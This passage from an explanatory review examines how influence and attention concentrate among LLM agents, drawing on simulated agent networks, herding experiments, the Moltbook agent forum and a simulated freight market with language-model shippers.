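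These amounts become the weight of a link from the sender to the receiver. The software then rescales the three links from each step so that they add one unit of each resource to the network in total. A link's final weight therefore depends on how its amounts compare with those of the other two links in the same step. If all three proposals go to one newcomer, its overall generosity makes no difference, but if they go to different receivers, the more generous ones create heavier links.

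### Where the shares settle

The software also determines which existing agents get to make and receive proposals. It first picks a type, and then picks an agent of that type at random. The more a type has communicated so far, the more likely the software is to pick it. With the default settings and equal numbers of both types, the chance of picking a type as sender is about

0.8 × (its share of all communication sent so far) + 0.1.

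A type that has sent 70% of the communication will be the sender 66% of the time. The same rule applies to receivers, based on the share of communication each type has received.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy predict the long-run result with an averaged equation that leaves out the luck of individual steps. Let s be a type's current share of the communication, and let F(s) be its expected share of the next step. F depends on how often the software picks each type and on how much receivers grant it. After many steps, one more has little effect on the total, so s moves slightly towards F(s) each time. It settles at a fixed point s*, where

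s* = F(s*).

At that point, the type's share of new communication equals its share of past communication. The full equation tracks six shares at once, one for sending and one for receiving each of the three resources.

Suppose one type of agent is the Explainer, the other is the Verifier, and every receiver grants Explainers 1.5 times as much as Verifiers. Under the default settings, the Explainers' share of communication sent settles at about 62%. If receivers treat both types alike, it settles at 50%, even if one type gets far ahead at the start.

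This convergence differs from preferential attachment between two identical agents, where early luck can leave either one with any share of their links. The proof assumes that feedback is too weak for luck to have a lasting effect. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) states that, in the simplified version with one share, raising a type's current share by one percentage point must raise its expected share of the next step by less than one point. Because the theorem assumes this condition, it can't be used to determine whether a real market would meet it or let an early leader lock in its advantage.

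To apply the equation, Zhang and Krishnamurthy trained a small model to predict how much a receiver would grant from the two agents' texts and types. The resulting predictions of each type's share were off by about 10% for one pair of OpenAI models and 11% for one pair of Google models. The small model imitates cross-attention, which language models use to weigh the relevance of information. But it works from text summaries made by a separate program, so its accuracy doesn't show that the agents' own attention worked this way.

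### Stronger models and favoured roles

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing the communication it sends by the communication it receives. In the example with Explainers and Verifiers, if each type receives half of the total, the Explainers' influence is 0.62/0.5 = 1.24 and the Verifiers' is 0.38/0.5 = 0.76.

When the types differed only in their models, the stronger model usually had more influence. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion one, though the size of the lead varied by task. Proprietary models also generally beat open ones from other companies, but this may be mostly because of size, since the Qwen and Mistral models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters.

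Roles could outweigh differences between models. When all agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Explainers had more influence than Verifiers, agents told to analyse comprehensively had more than agents told to be selective, and debaters arguing for a proposition had more than their opponents. GPT agents showed the same pattern. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave the weaker Gemini model to the favoured roles and the stronger one to the others, the favoured roles typically still had more influence.

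They call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of senior positions. An average glass-ceiling effect occurs when one type of agent has much less influence than another in the long run, despite being at least as capable. A tail effect occurs when that type also becomes vanishingly rare among the most influential agents.

The comparison with a glass ceiling is questionable for Verifiers. A Verifier's job is to check what other agents say, so it should receive a lot of information. This lowers its influence score even if it does its job well. Receivers are also instructed to consider a pitch's confidence, which may favour agents that present answers over agents that look for mistakes.

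Receivers also see the sender's role and the name of its model, so it is unclear how much they respond to these labels and how much to the pitch. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) reports that agents choose partners based on the partners' described personalities even when capability is the same. Agents with no assigned personality most often chose conscientious partners, but conscientious agents mostly chose vigilant or open ones. An experiment that hid the labels but kept the pitches would help separate the effects of each.

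In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the format of agents' persona descriptions but kept the content equivalent. In a simulated echo chamber, this changed whom agents interacted with and the network that formed. An advantage for Explainers in one experiment might therefore shrink or disappear if someone rewrote the instructions.

### How true and false claims spread

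After a network had formed, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze its links and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds. The weight of a link determined how much text, conversation and reasoning effort went into each exchange. They then counted how many agents gave correct or false answers in each round and averaged the counts over 50 questions.

Correct answers became more common and false ones less common when the prominent agents were reliable, and the reverse happened when they were unreliable. False claims from central agents reached much of the network, while those from agents at the edge often didn't spread. All agents in this test ran on the same model, so the difference in reliability didn't come from model strength.

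A network designer could use preferential attachment to spread accurate information. In an earlier study, *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) built it into a centrally run network. Agents rated their neighbours, and the network then changed its links to give agents with good reputations more influence. This reduces false answers only if agents can recognise which neighbours are reliable.

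Zhang and Krishnamurthy also tested weakening the favoured type's advantage. They subtracted a fixed amount, β, from the weight of every link from a favoured agent to one of the other type, such as from an Explainer to a Verifier, without letting any weight fall below zero. Raising β modestly improved the answers when the favoured agents were less reliable, because receivers gave other sources more consideration. It made the answers worse when the favoured agents were more reliable, because it cut off good information. Both patterns also appeared in the debates.

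According to the abstract, strengthening preferential attachment also improves performance when stronger agents are central. The published intervention can't show this because β only weakens links. It also weakens them by the same amount whether or not the sender is prominent, so it reduces one type's advantage without changing how prominence attracts new links.

Changing the software's selection rule would be a more direct test. The rule contains a constant that gives less prominent types some chance of being picked. In the earlier example, multiplying this constant by ten would reduce the Explainers' long-run share from 62% to about 56%. Zhang and Krishnamurthy could then check whether the answers got better or worse.

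### Feedback from the software

Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the selection rule and the agents' decisions jointly produce the network, but their published prompts suggest that the two have separate effects. Receivers learn the sender's role and model but not how many links it has, so they can't knowingly prefer well-connected senders. The preference for one type of agent seems to come from the models, while the software gives successful agents more opportunities.

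The software's selection rule can add a lot to one type's lead. If existing agents of both types were equally likely to send proposals, receivers who granted Explainers 1.5 times as much would give them about 55% of the communication. The selection rule raises that share to 62%, which more than doubles the Explainers' lead over an equal split. But the rule can't create a lasting lead unless receivers favour one type.

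A real search service could have the same effect by showing successful types of agent more often. The experiment is therefore useful evidence of what happens when agents with a preference use a platform that rewards popularity, but weak evidence that agents would create the feedback themselves.

The shape of the networks isn't conclusive either. Zhang and Krishnamurthy point out that a few agents had many links, unlike in a standard random network with a fixed set of members. But in any growing network, older agents have had more time to collect links, even if every newcomer chooses at random. A better comparison would be a growing network with the same three events in which agents choose at random.

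Even when one type of agent has a large lead, the protocol rules out a single dominant agent. Once the software has chosen a type, it is equally likely to pick any agent of that type, however many links that agent already has. As more agents join, each one's chance of being picked falls, and its share of communication shrinks towards zero.

A company that ran every agent of one type could still become dominant. A type's share doesn't shrink as the network grows, so a company running all the Explainers could keep 62% of the communication indefinitely. Per-agent measures would miss this, just as they miss one owner holding many small accounts.

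Even this would be a lead in communication, not necessarily in wealth, because the agents don't pay each other or compete for a limited supply of goods. Influence is also a ratio, the share of communication a type sends divided by the share it receives, so a type that communicates little can still score high. If one type sends 30% of the communication and receives 20%, its influence is 1.5. The other type sends 70% and receives 80%, so its influence is 0.88, although it sends more than twice as much.

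### Popularity when agents can judge quality

Letting language models judge the options for themselves is a stricter test of whether they follow popularity. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the Music Lab experiment for 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

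As in Music Lab, some agents chose independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers ran eight separate worlds for each model with the songs in random order, and eight more with the most recommended at the top. All agents in a world used the same model.

Showing agents how popular each song was changed every model's choices from those of its independent agents. On average, the difference was about nine times as large as for Music Lab's human participants when songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when popular songs came first. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did.

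More capable models were less affected. Models that reason before answering diverged less from their independent choices, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. Compared with each group's own independent choices, inequality rose less among reasoning models than among people, and rose more among the other models.

Papachristou and Yuan had found the opposite trend, with newer models more attracted to hubs. The results probably differ because the agents had different information. Papachristou and Yuan's agents could see only the network, so a capable model could follow its structure more consistently. Hashemi and colleagues' agents could read the lyrics, which gave capable models another basis for choosing. Listing agents by popularity alone may therefore be riskier than letting buyers compare the agents' work.

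More capable models didn't reliably correct early mistakes, though. In 15 of 16 Music Lab worlds, people's later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier choices did. For the language models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the change averaged close to zero when popular songs came first. A mediocre seller with a lucky start might therefore keep its advantage longer among these agents than among people.

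The comparison with people is only approximate, because the human participants listened to the songs and chose how many to try, whereas the language models read lyrics and always tried four. As in Music Lab, the set of songs was fixed, so the results are weak evidence about dominance in a growing market. Agents may also herd less in markets where they run on many different models than in markets where they all share the same preferences.

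### Contact without a list of candidates

Most of these experiments presented agents with a set of options or a particular proposal. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) instead let 50 agents decide whether to talk, with whom and how. The agents had different personas, kept their own memories and had no assigned goal. They could use a public feed, private messages or group chats. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point.

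At first, nearly every agent was in contact with others. After 65 hours, the connected core consisted of a few lasting pairs. In any hour, a pair that had been talking for less than seven hours had a 57% chance of falling silent, and a silent pair had about a 1% chance of talking again. Pairs that had been in contact for seven hours or more usually kept talking.

Past contact therefore led mostly to more contact with the same partner. This kind of reinforcement can make a customer loyal to a seller without making that seller popular with others. Some pairs formed in several worlds, more often than the agents' general sociability would explain, but this result held only for the main combination of model and personas.

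Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air had more connections and more lasting partners than those in the main experiment, which used Qwen3.5. No new agents joined these worlds, so the experiments couldn't test the kind of growth that produces hubs in Barabási and Albert's model. The agents also had nothing to buy or sell. A conversation needs continued effort from both sides, whereas a software seller may be able to serve thousands of customers without remembering any of them.

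## The network that formed among agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents. Thousands of unrelated people set up the agents and nobody designed the network, whereas in the previous section's experiments, researchers decided what the agents could see and whom they could contact. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026, and within a week it reported over 1.5 million registered agents. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, counted only about 175,000 active agents in the first two months, and half of all the comments appeared in the first nine days. Meta bought the platform in March. It was still online in August, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026).

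*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook. They usually join through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. The owner installs a Moltbook add-on and confirms the account by email and with a post on X. Every 30 minutes (originally every few hours), the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed and may comment or write a post. Agents can also follow each other and upvote posts, and each account has a reputation score called karma.

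### Two kinds of hub

Most of the network studies draw a link from each commenter to the author of the post. These links record attention, not deals.

For *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts between 28 January and 8 February. Only about 1% of the links between agents ran in both directions, so an agent that commented on another's posts almost never got a comment back. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% in a much larger dataset that runs to 9 March. They compare this with 22% for followers on Twitter and 30–60% in other online communities. Price and colleagues could download at most 100 comments per post, so they missed some links, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

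In a one-way network, a hub can be an account that comments on many others or one that many others comment on. No account was in the top 20 for both. The busiest commenter commented on 3,473 accounts, while the most popular author received comments from 423. An account called Senator_Tommy received comments from 288 accounts and commented on only 12.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares the platform with human networks, using 17,417 accounts and 161,320 links collected on 2 February. Moltbook had more clustering than nearly all of the human networks, meaning that two accounts linked to the same third account were more likely to be linked to each other. Its hubs also tended to link to accounts with few links, whereas in clustered human networks well-connected people tend to link to each other. Both features were stronger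 than in randomly rewired versions of the network where each account kept the same number of links, so the existence of hubs alone doesn't explain them.

### The core, and what happens without the hubs

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) looked for a core among 39,924 accounts and 1.54 million comments. The method deletes every account with fewer than a set number of links, repeats this until all remaining accounts have at least that many links to each other, and then raises the number. Half the accounts had been deleted by the time the minimum reached eight links. At 102, the highest minimum that any accounts met, 343 remained, or 0.9% of the total. Each had links to at least about 30% of the others.

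Sodano and colleagues then removed accounts and measured how much of the largest connected group survived:

| Accounts removed | Chosen at random | Most commented-on first | Busiest commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing accounts at random did little damage beyond the loss of the accounts themselves. Removing the roughly 400 accounts that received the most comments did only slightly more, but removing the same number of busy commenters cut off about a quarter of the network.

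This is probably because mass commenters reply to posts that nobody else answers. Such a comment may be the post's author's only link to other agents, so the author becomes isolated if the commenter disappears, but loses little more than a comment. Unlike the critical traders in earlier sections, these hubs don't control a route that others need, because any agent can comment directly on any post. *MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 agents over 30 days. The top 1% held 46% of the positions on the shortest routes between other agents, but those positions also gave them no way to charge for anything.

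### How much attention the leaders got

The concentration of attention depends on what researchers counted and when:

| Measure | Source | Period (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | Top 1%: 97% |
| Upvotes | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Top 1%: 43.5% |
| Overall engagement | *MoltGraph* | 30 days | Top 1%: 29% |
| Incoming comment links | Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February | Top 10%: nearly half |
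| Posts written | Ayan | 27 January–29 March | Top 1%: 31.7% |

Price and colleagues report a post with 886,840 upvotes, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found none with more than 7,858, even though their data cover the same dates and an additional month. Moltbook probably deleted the most extreme posts or corrected their counts between the two data collections. If so, the 97% figure mostly reflects a few faked or faulty totals. When Price and colleagues left out the 16 most upvoted accounts, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.992 to 0.837, which still indicates very unequal attention.

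Karma comes closest to showing a single dominant account. The leading account had written four posts and had 235,000 karma, or 7% of the total of about 3.1 million implied by the averages that Zerhoudi and colleagues report. They conclude that someone allocated this karma from outside, but it could also be left over from posts with inflated votes.

Measured by number of commenters, the most popular author received only about 0.4% of all links in Price and colleagues' network and 0.2% in Sodano and colleagues' larger one. This is consistent with the top author's share shrinking as the network grows, although the two teams collected their data differently.

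The most influential agents also changed over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) built a separate network for each day and found no lasting core of influential agents. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, found that links were very unequally distributed in all eight weeks they examined. Both findings can be right if different accounts had the most links at different times. Moltbook therefore had hubs and very unequal attention, but there is no good evidence of a dominant agent.

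### Where the hubs came from

Automated mass posting explains many of the busiest commenters. In the first two weeks of data examined in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a shared script. The four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened. In Sodano and colleagues' data, one account wrote almost 121,000 comments, 8% of the total.

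Scripts are a weaker explanation for the popular authors. The four accounts almost always commented on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, so they spread attention around. Lu and colleagues looked for signs of puppet accounts, such as duplicated content and synchronised posting, and found at least one such sign in 66% of agents. Removing these agents lowered the Gini coefficient for links only from 0.86 to 0.78.

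People may have controlled some of the hubs. A security flaw let anyone post as any agent for a time, and owners can always tell their agents what to write. Li tried to detect human direction from the timing of posts, reasoning that an agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals unless a person prompts it. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly enough to count as autonomous and 55% irregularly enough to suggest human influence. The rest were unclear.

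This test has a serious weakness because an irregular rhythm may come from a script that works in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their study, but many of these acted several times a minute, far too fast for a person. Li also checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown of the platform, but says in one place that human-directed agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did.

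It isn't clear how many people were behind the agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But they could check only agents with a linked X account, and 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could easily have created dozens of them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public records alone can't show how far the agents made their own decisions.

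Accounts that started posting earlier tended to get far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group had a median of 21 upvotes and the latest had 1. This is consistent with preferential attachment, but the early accounts also had more days to collect votes and fewer competitors, and Moltbook may have promoted some of them. Comments have timestamps, so researchers could test whether accounts with more links gained new ones faster. They can't do the same for upvotes, because Moltbook publishes only the totals.

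Moltbook's design could direct attention to accounts that already had it. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a homepage with a sortable feed and a leaderboard based on karma. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got a response. Posts by accounts with over 1,000 karma got a response 96% of the time, while most posts on the platform got no comments. But an account could also have high karma because its posts were better, or because its owner had paid for votes.

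The checklist gave the platform even more direct control. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. This would have helped established accounts, if only briefly. Around 1 March, Moltbook added an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Suggestions had less effect than limits. When Moltbook added upvoting to the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Other things were changing at the same time, so these comparisons are approximate.

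There is little evidence that the language models themselves favoured popular accounts. Li found that 86% of first contacts between two agents happened on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and under 1% on posts with 100 or more. Agents seem to have mostly replied to whatever was new in the feed. But a new post by a famous account also starts with no upvotes, so the agents could still have favoured famous authors.

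Lu and colleagues attribute the hubs to the platform's design, partly because 22 different models produced the same network structure in their experiments. But they assigned the links in those experiments, so the structure could hardly have varied with the model.

Moltbook's public data don't include which posts each agent saw before it commented. Without that information, researchers can't distinguish an agent that prefers popular authors from one that has no preference but whose feed is full of popular authors' posts. The platform's owner could distinguish the two by showing some agents the feed in random order.

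### Attention and money

Agents can't spend upvotes or karma, and Moltbook doesn't pay for them. A prominent agent might use its audience to find customers or promote a token it owns, but the network studies measured comments and votes, not income.

The closest thing to an economy on Moltbook was a system that let agents collect tokens by posting often, even if nobody paid attention to them. Ayan found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts were token transactions, mostly short lines of code that claim, or "mint", an amount of a cryptocurrency such as CLAW. Outside developers introduced this system. Their website reads the posts and credits the tokens to the agents that wrote them, and an agent with a linked digital wallet can then claim them. Only 8% of the transaction posts received any comment, and under 4% of agents wrote both these and ordinary posts. Ayan did not measure what the tokens were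 worth.

Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for a link between Moltbook posts and real transactions. Agents had posted 12,470 different Ethereum addresses, of which 3,529 had ever been active. In a small random sample, several of the transactions happened well before the address appeared on Moltbook, so the posts can't have caused them. Attention to the platform as a whole may have moved more money. Li mentions a cryptocurrency that rose by 1,800% amid excitement about conscious machines, but those gains went to whoever held it, not necessarily to the owners of popular agents.

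*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found an identical minting message posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and suggests that a few operators each ran many accounts. Counting tokens per account therefore wouldn't reliably show who was getting rich.

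## A simulated freight market with language-model shippers

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies a simulated market in which language-model agents hire trucking companies. The researchers logged every prompt and answer, covering about 190,000 choices. Unlike Moltbook's public data, these logs show what each agent saw before it chose. Popular trucking companies fill up and become more expensive, which partly counteracts their popularity, whereas agents on Moltbook didn't have to pay for choosing a popular account.

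Real companies have started to sell agents for this job. The logistics company project44 describes one that selects carriers, compares contract rates with market rates and learns from past shipments.

### The rules

Fifty agents act for shippers, companies with goods to move. Each shipper has one load to send every day for 30 days, and 20 carriers compete for the loads. Only the shippers use language models; the carriers follow simple fixed rules. In the standard version, all 50 shippers run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Other versions use Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

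For each load, an agent sees a list of carriers in random order, with each one's price, customer rating, number of ratings, daily capacity and a score for its specialty. It also sees its last five shipments and its own priority. Ten agents put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten specialty, while the last ten weigh everything evenly. The agent then ranks three carriers, and the platform offers them the load in that order until one has room. If all three are full, nobody carries the load and the shipper loses 0.3. (All prices and losses here are per ton and unit of distance.)

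A carrier can take between 27 and 70 tons a day, or about two to four loads of the average 16 tons. Total capacity is 30% above expected demand, so the carriers could take nearly every load if the agents spread out among them.

Each day, a carrier raises its price by 1% for every 10% that demand exceeded its capacity, and cuts it at the same rate when demand fell short. A carrier with room for 60 tons raises its price by 40% if it gets requests for 300 tons and cuts it by 5% if it gets requests for 30. Prices can't go above 1.5 or below a floor slightly above cost. A delivery is worth 1.2 to the shipper.

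After each delivery, the shipper leaves a review, which is positive with a probability equal to the carrier's hidden reliability. Reliability affects only the reviews, not the deliveries, so ratings can influence which carriers shippers choose but can't help them avoid failed deliveries. In one set of carriers, a few started with up to 180 reviews and four started with none.

### Measuring concentration by first choices

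Ezaki and colleagues keep a running total of the first choices each carrier receives. Each first choice adds 1, and every total shrinks by 5% at the end of each day, so recent choices count for more. Their index is the top three carriers' share of the combined total, and they report its average over the last five days as the final value.

If the agents spread their choices evenly, any three of the 20 carriers would have 15% of the record. Agents choosing at random produce an index of about 0.18, because some carriers are chosen more often by chance. On day 30, the first week still makes up about 12% of the record, so the index somewhat overstates concentration in a market that has been spreading out.

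### One market over 30 days

In one run, 37 of the 50 agents made the same carrier their first choice on day one. At the average weight, their loads would have totalled nearly 600 tons, over eight times the largest carrier's capacity, so most had to go to second or third choices or go unshipped. The favourite's price rose to the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

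Many agents turned to cheap carriers with few or no reviews. The best of these had a reliability of 0.90 but started with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84. New sellers often get stuck because nobody hires them without a rating and they can't earn a rating without being hired. Here, crowding at popular carriers helped new ones get hired.

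By the last week, the agents had split by priority, with those that put cost first paying 0.50 on average and those that put reliability first paying 1.48. The index settled at 0.44, which reflected a few favourites for each kind of shipper rather than a single favourite for the whole market.

The reliability-first agents were losing money. Paying 1.48 for a delivery worth 1.2 loses 0.28, almost as much as leaving the load behind. Their prompt didn't include the value of a delivery, so they couldn't calculate the loss.

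Other markets stayed much more concentrated under the same rules. In the last week of one run, three groups of agents still made a single carrier their first choice 58–68% of the time, giving it at least 35% of all first choices. The cost-first agents never chose it.

To see whether better information would help, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the live ratings with either the carriers' true reliability or ratings frozen at their starting values. They ran each version on the same ten sets of carriers. The final index averaged 0.46 with live ratings, 0.46 with true reliability and 0.43 with frozen ratings. In every version, the index ranged from about a third to nearly two thirds across individual markets. About 76% of the variation came from differences between the ten markets, including which carriers were in them. Music Lab's unpredictability was of a different kind, since the same songs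 succeeded in one world and failed in another.

### Full trucks and rising prices

Ezaki and colleagues conclude that full trucks spread out the demand, while rising prices only affected how quickly it spread. They slowed the daily price response from the normal 10% of the gap to 5% and 2%. On day two, the original favourite had 23% of first choices at 10%, 30% at 5% and 41% at 2%. By day 30, its share was roughly 15–17% at every speed. Carriers without initial ratings still carried 160 loads at the slowest speed, compared with 196 at the normal one.

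This test doesn't fully separate the two forces. Even at the slowest speed, a carrier that got requests for ten times its capacity would raise its price by 18% a day, so prices could still change a lot in a month. Full trucks immediately change who carries a load, but an agent's next first choice can respond only to the prices and past shipments in its prompt. A market with fixed prices would show whether past shipments alone are enough to change that choice. The test also had only three runs at each of the slower speeds.

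### Why the agents agreed

Agents chose the same carrier on day one because they had similar preferences. They can't have copied each other, because they had no information about each other's choices that day. In one set of carriers, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable, established ones. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all chose it more often than any other, and between 19 and 38 of the 50 agents put it first.

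Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as farmers in a crop monoculture all plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can be harmful even when the algorithm is better than the alternatives. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. Each can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a shared, more accurate one. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second gets that ranking's second choice, whereas its own ranking would give it a fresh chance to spot the best remaining candidate. Each firm may still do better by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

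Agreement causes a more immediate problem in the freight market, because one carrier can't serve everyone. Shippers do better if they choose different carriers, and language models seem to be bad at this. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When participants were rewarded only for answering differently from their partners, two copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models matched less often, but more often than people did. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a study of over 350 models that found about 60% agreement on incorrect answers.

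The freight agents were not trying to choose differently from one another. Their prompt warned that a first choice might be full, but it did not mention that 49 similar agents were choosing at the same time.

The shippers' agreement does not necessarily show that something is wrong with the models. A carrier that is both cheap and reliable would appeal to most people too, and the study had no human shippers for comparison. Models' favourites differ more when the options are harder to rank. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had older models from the same three companies shop for real products. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it about 25% of the time. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models choosing between Amazon sellers gave quite different weights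 to price, ratings and number of reviews. The 50 shippers in the freight study also shared one prompt template, and Ezaki and colleagues consider the shippers' day-one agreement an upper bound for real companies, which would build their agents differently.

Some researchers think the dangers of monoculture are exaggerated. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They are responding to the worry that a candidate rejected by one employer will be rejected everywhere. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) gives the mathematical reason the number stays the same, which is that the score needed to get a place falls when firms' assessments become more alike. Hedden and Raghavan allow one exception, that searches may fail because firms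 all pursue the same candidates.

The freight market is an example of that exception. Carriers had more than enough total capacity, but about one load in ten went undelivered because all three of the shipper's chosen carriers were full. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the language models with a fixed formula that scored the carriers identically for every shipper, only 23% of loads were delivered. Shippers that all choose the same three carriers can't do much better, because three carriers can take at most 210 of the roughly 800 tons sent each day.

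### Longer lists and overlapping choices

In the markets described so far, every agent saw all 20 carriers. Ezaki and colleagues also tested shorter lists of 3, 5, 10 or 15 carriers, drawn at random for each load. For GPT agents, the final index stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 with up to 10 carriers on the list, then rose to 0.40 with 15 and 0.43 with 20. The 0.43 figure comes from five runs, while the 0.46 given earlier comes from ten. Gemini agents followed the same pattern and reached 0.51. Claude agents stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 at every list length.

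Longer lists raised the day-one favourite's overall share because more agents saw it, even though those who saw it were much less likely to choose it. Agents chose the favourite 57% of the time when it was on a list of three, but only 14% of the time when it was on a list of 20. A list of three includes any given carrier only 15% of the time, while a list of 20 always does, so the favourite's overall share rose from about 9% (0.57 × 0.15) to 14%.

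Ezaki and colleagues conclude that agents didn't become more attached to the favourite, but this doesn't quite follow, because a longer list also has more rivals on it. An agent choosing at random would pick the favourite 33% of the time from a list of three and 5% of the time from a list of 20. The agents in the simulation therefore picked it 1.7 times as often as a random chooser would from the short list, and 2.8 times as often from the long one.

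Their second test is more convincing. They took how often agents had chosen each carrier on day one, kept those frequencies fixed, and repeatedly drew new lists of each length. Prices, ratings and full trucks played no part in this replay, so only the lists could change the result. The table compares the replay with the GPT markets and with the result calculated for a market where every agent ranks all the carriers identically.

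| Carriers on each list | Chance that a given carrier is listed | Top-three share with identical rankings | Top-three share in the replay | Final index, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 40% | 44% | 0.26–0.31 |
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 57% | 0.26–0.31 |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 73% | 0.26–0.31 |
| 15 | 75% | 99% | 78% | 0.40 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.43 |

With three carriers per list, most lists don't include any of the top three, so agents can't concentrate their choices much even if they agree completely. (The replay can exceed 40% because it measures single days, when some carriers get ahead by chance.) Longer lists overlap more, so the agents' shared preferences can have a greater effect.

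But overlap doesn't explain everything. In the replay, concentration rises most between 3 and 10 carriers, where the GPT markets stayed flat. Full trucks and rising prices must have cancelled out the increase up to ten carriers but only part of it after that, and it isn't clear why. The model also matters, since markets with Claude agents never became more concentrated even though the agents saw equally long lists.

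Ezaki and colleagues advise platforms to show fewer than about ten carriers. But short lists helped here only because each agent got a different random one. If a platform showed everyone the same three carriers, every agent's first choice would be one of those three. Real search services rank sellers, so the top-ranked ones will appear on most lists, however short.

The number ten may not apply to other markets either. Ezaki and colleagues don't know whether the result depends on the length of the list or the fraction of carriers on it. If overlap is the main cause, it should depend on the fraction. In a market with 2,000 carriers, a random list of ten would include any given carrier only 0.5% of the time.

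### Showing how much room is left

Ezaki and colleagues then tested four changes to the standard market, with five runs each. Only one had a clear effect. When agents could see how much room each carrier had left that day, the final index fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The highest value in the five runs with this change was 0.33, lower than in every run without it.

This worked by preventing the initial pile-up. On day one, the HHI of first choices was about 1,100, compared with 3,100 in the standard market. Shippers found trucks for almost every load, and their average surplus (the value of their deliveries minus what they paid, counting losses on undelivered loads) rose from 0.19 to 0.41.

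About two fifths of the shippers' gain came from carriers. Shippers gained 0.22, but the combined surplus of shippers and carriers rose by only 0.13, from 0.63 to 0.76, so carriers' profit must have fallen by 0.09, from 0.44 to 0.35. It fell mostly because popular carriers no longer got crowded enough to charge the maximum. Ezaki and colleagues say the gain wasn't a transfer from carriers because the combined surplus rose, but that rise accounts for only about three fifths of the gain.

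*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a theoretical study, supports the same remedy. In its model, firms that share an algorithm make better choices when the platform reveals how much competition there is for each applicant, and both firms and applicants benefit.

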